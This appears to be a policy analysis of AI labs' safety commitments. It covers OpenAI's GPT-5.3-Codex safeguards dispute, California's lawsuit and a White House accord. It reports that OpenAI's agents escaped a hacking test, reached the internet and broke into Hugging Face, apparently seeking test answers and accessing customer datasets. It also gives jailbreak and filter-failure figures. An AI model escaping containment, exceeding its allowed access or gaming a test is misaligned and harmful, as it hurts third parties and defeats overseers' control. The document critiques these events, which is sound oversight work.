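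According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wasn't certain that the model was this capable but could no longer rule it out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. In the most realistic test, which simulates attacks on a computer network, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card had predicted in November 2025 that models would cross the threshold for this rating "in the near future".

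A High rating is supposed to trigger four kinds of protection (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The system card describes what OpenAI had ready for each at launch.

| Protection | In place on 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Security against theft of the model | Access controls, monitoring and insider-risk programmes |
| Safeguards against misuse by customers | Refusal training, a two-stage filter, account bans, and identity checks for frequent high-risk users |
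| Help for defenders | A trusted access programme, and free security scanning for some open-source projects |
| Safeguards against misalignment in heavy internal use | Monitoring of staff use of Codex, which reviewed activity after the fact |

The dispute was about the last row, safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their research. OpenAI wrote that its monitoring didn't prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the internal document it uses to show that protections are sufficient.

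OpenAI did release the safeguards against misuse with the model, so their release lag was zero, but they were far from complete. On deliberately difficult examples, the filter's second stage caught 88.8% of the model's risky responses, and only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were risky. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six. OpenAI said it would fix these but decided they didn't justify delaying the launch, because they had taken considerable effort to find and other safeguards remained.

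The Midas Project accused OpenAI of launching GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required, and therefore of possibly breaking SB 53. OpenAI disagreed. It said in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring these safeguards for internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it had meant to require them only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company was "confident in our compliance".

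OpenAI's rule makes some sense as policy. Sabotaging a research programme requires persistence as well as skill, so a model that can break into computers but loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to do it. A company might reasonably wait until a model has both before building expensive defences.

OpenAI's position is weaker as an account of what the framework required. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release that depended on it. The framework was ten months old by then, and OpenAI had expected a High model since at least November.

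OpenAI also had no reliable way to tell whether its condition had been met. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had listed long-range autonomy as a research category, meaning a possible danger for which the company was still developing tests. According to the system card, OpenAI still had no robust test or threshold for it in February 2026 and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its own experts. Without a threshold, a company can keep concluding that its latest model is not too autonomous.

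Some evidence in the card counts against OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI wrote that the model's progress through long simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers found that it kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Neither result proves that the model could have sabotaged OpenAI's research unaided, and Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that it rarely acted deceptively. But the first two findings make OpenAI's confident conclusion hard to accept without a proper test.

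The disputed safeguard was also the one customers were least likely to notice. A business that buys a coding model can see whether it refuses harmful requests, and a security firm can see whether it qualifies for trusted access, but neither can see how closely OpenAI monitors the model on its own computers. If the competition argument is right, we would expect companies to fall short of their promises on safeguards like this one, which customers can't see.

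The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports an industry-wide pattern in which commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with launching a model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

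Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. Hugging Face said the intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions. After its investigation, it said five customer datasets had been accessed.

Switching off the filters is a normal part of measuring what a model can do. With them off, the test environment and the monitoring were the main protections for everyone outside OpenAI, and both failed.

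In the February dispute, OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the extra safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. The model that attacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy", Johnston told Nolan, "so where are the safeguards now". That model had worked by itself over a weekend. So even on OpenAI's reading of the framework, the misalignment safeguards now seemed to be due.

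Johnston, Calvin and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network also thought the models might have reached the framework's Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston acknowledged some doubt, because the definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in this attack may not have been serious enough. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models met the standard. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report.

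Nobody has shown that the missing safeguards would have prevented the attack. They were meant for models that OpenAI's own staff use heavily, and a hacking test may not count as that kind of use. GPT-5.3-Codex also predates the models involved. Still, better monitoring of what models do inside the company might have caught the agents before Hugging Face did.

The attack also exposed a gap in SB 53. The law requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but according to KQED, these include only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore had no duty under SB 53 to tell the state about the break-in. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work isn't finished.

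OpenAI strengthened its controls over the following weeks. On 18 August it said that the attack and the early results from Astra had made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems. OpenAI published the technical report on 26 August. In October outside testers reported that some of OpenAI's internal training runs had gone unmonitored, and the company has since extended its monitoring.

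OpenAI announced these stronger controls 194 days after they were due, if the Midas Project is right about what the framework required. By OpenAI's interpretation, they were due only once it had a model with both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy. Nobody outside the company can determine when that was, because OpenAI never published a threshold for autonomy.

### California's lawsuit

Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California announced a formal investigation in September, and the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that the state subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence at the end of that month.

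On 16 November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company didn't follow its internal policies. The state calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

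California's complaint says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, that is roughly a third of the total.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major lab had identified. He told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The state, however, accuses the company of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knew about.

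Pusateri has a point about the other labs. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other advocacy groups joined that month, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. It alleges that several companies have investigated large numbers of similar events. But if OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, the fact that its competitors' agents also escaped does not excuse it.

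California based its case on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, both far older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids fraudulent business practices, so it can apply to a misleading promise about safety wherever the company made it, including in a blog post. Public nuisance law covers harm to the public at large. The California Attorney General's Office announced the lawsuit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which argues that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost" of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments, a cost economists would call an externality.

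The financial risk to OpenAI depends on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the company and the foundation that controls it. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under a court order. Such an order could matter more than the fine, because a judge could then punish OpenAI for ignoring a required safeguard. The court hasn't yet ruled on any of these claims.

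### The White House accord

Companies made another set of voluntary promises while California was investigating. On 29 September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

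These promises have near deadlines, unlike most of those from 2023, and outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies have to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor could start work without knowing what a company must do to pass.

Hiring an auditor would also do little by itself to fulfill the promise. A company could meet the December deadline by renaming an existing safety team and signing a contract for a narrow review that nobody outside the company reads. By the end of the month, each company should at least name its auditor and say which models and internal systems the auditor may examine, who can stop the auditor from publishing, and what power its safety team has to delay a launch. Only two of the 16 companies in the White House study had shown that they empowered their safety teams, and OpenAI and Anthropic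 weren't among them.

The January standards will need to be specific enough to show when a company has failed to meet them. A standard that called for "appropriate monitoring of internal models" would invite another argument like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. A standard that required companies to monitor every training run above a stated size and review alerts by a deadline would be much harder to reinterpret after a launch. The standards should also suit each company's business, because Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, has different risks to control from a company that runs a chatbot.

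After that, delivery would mean a published audit that lists the tests each company passed and failed, with dates for fixing the failures. Under the White House study's six-month rule, the first progress reports would be due by 29 March 2027. The accord is voluntary, but a company that falsely claims to have kept it could still face a lawsuit like California's.
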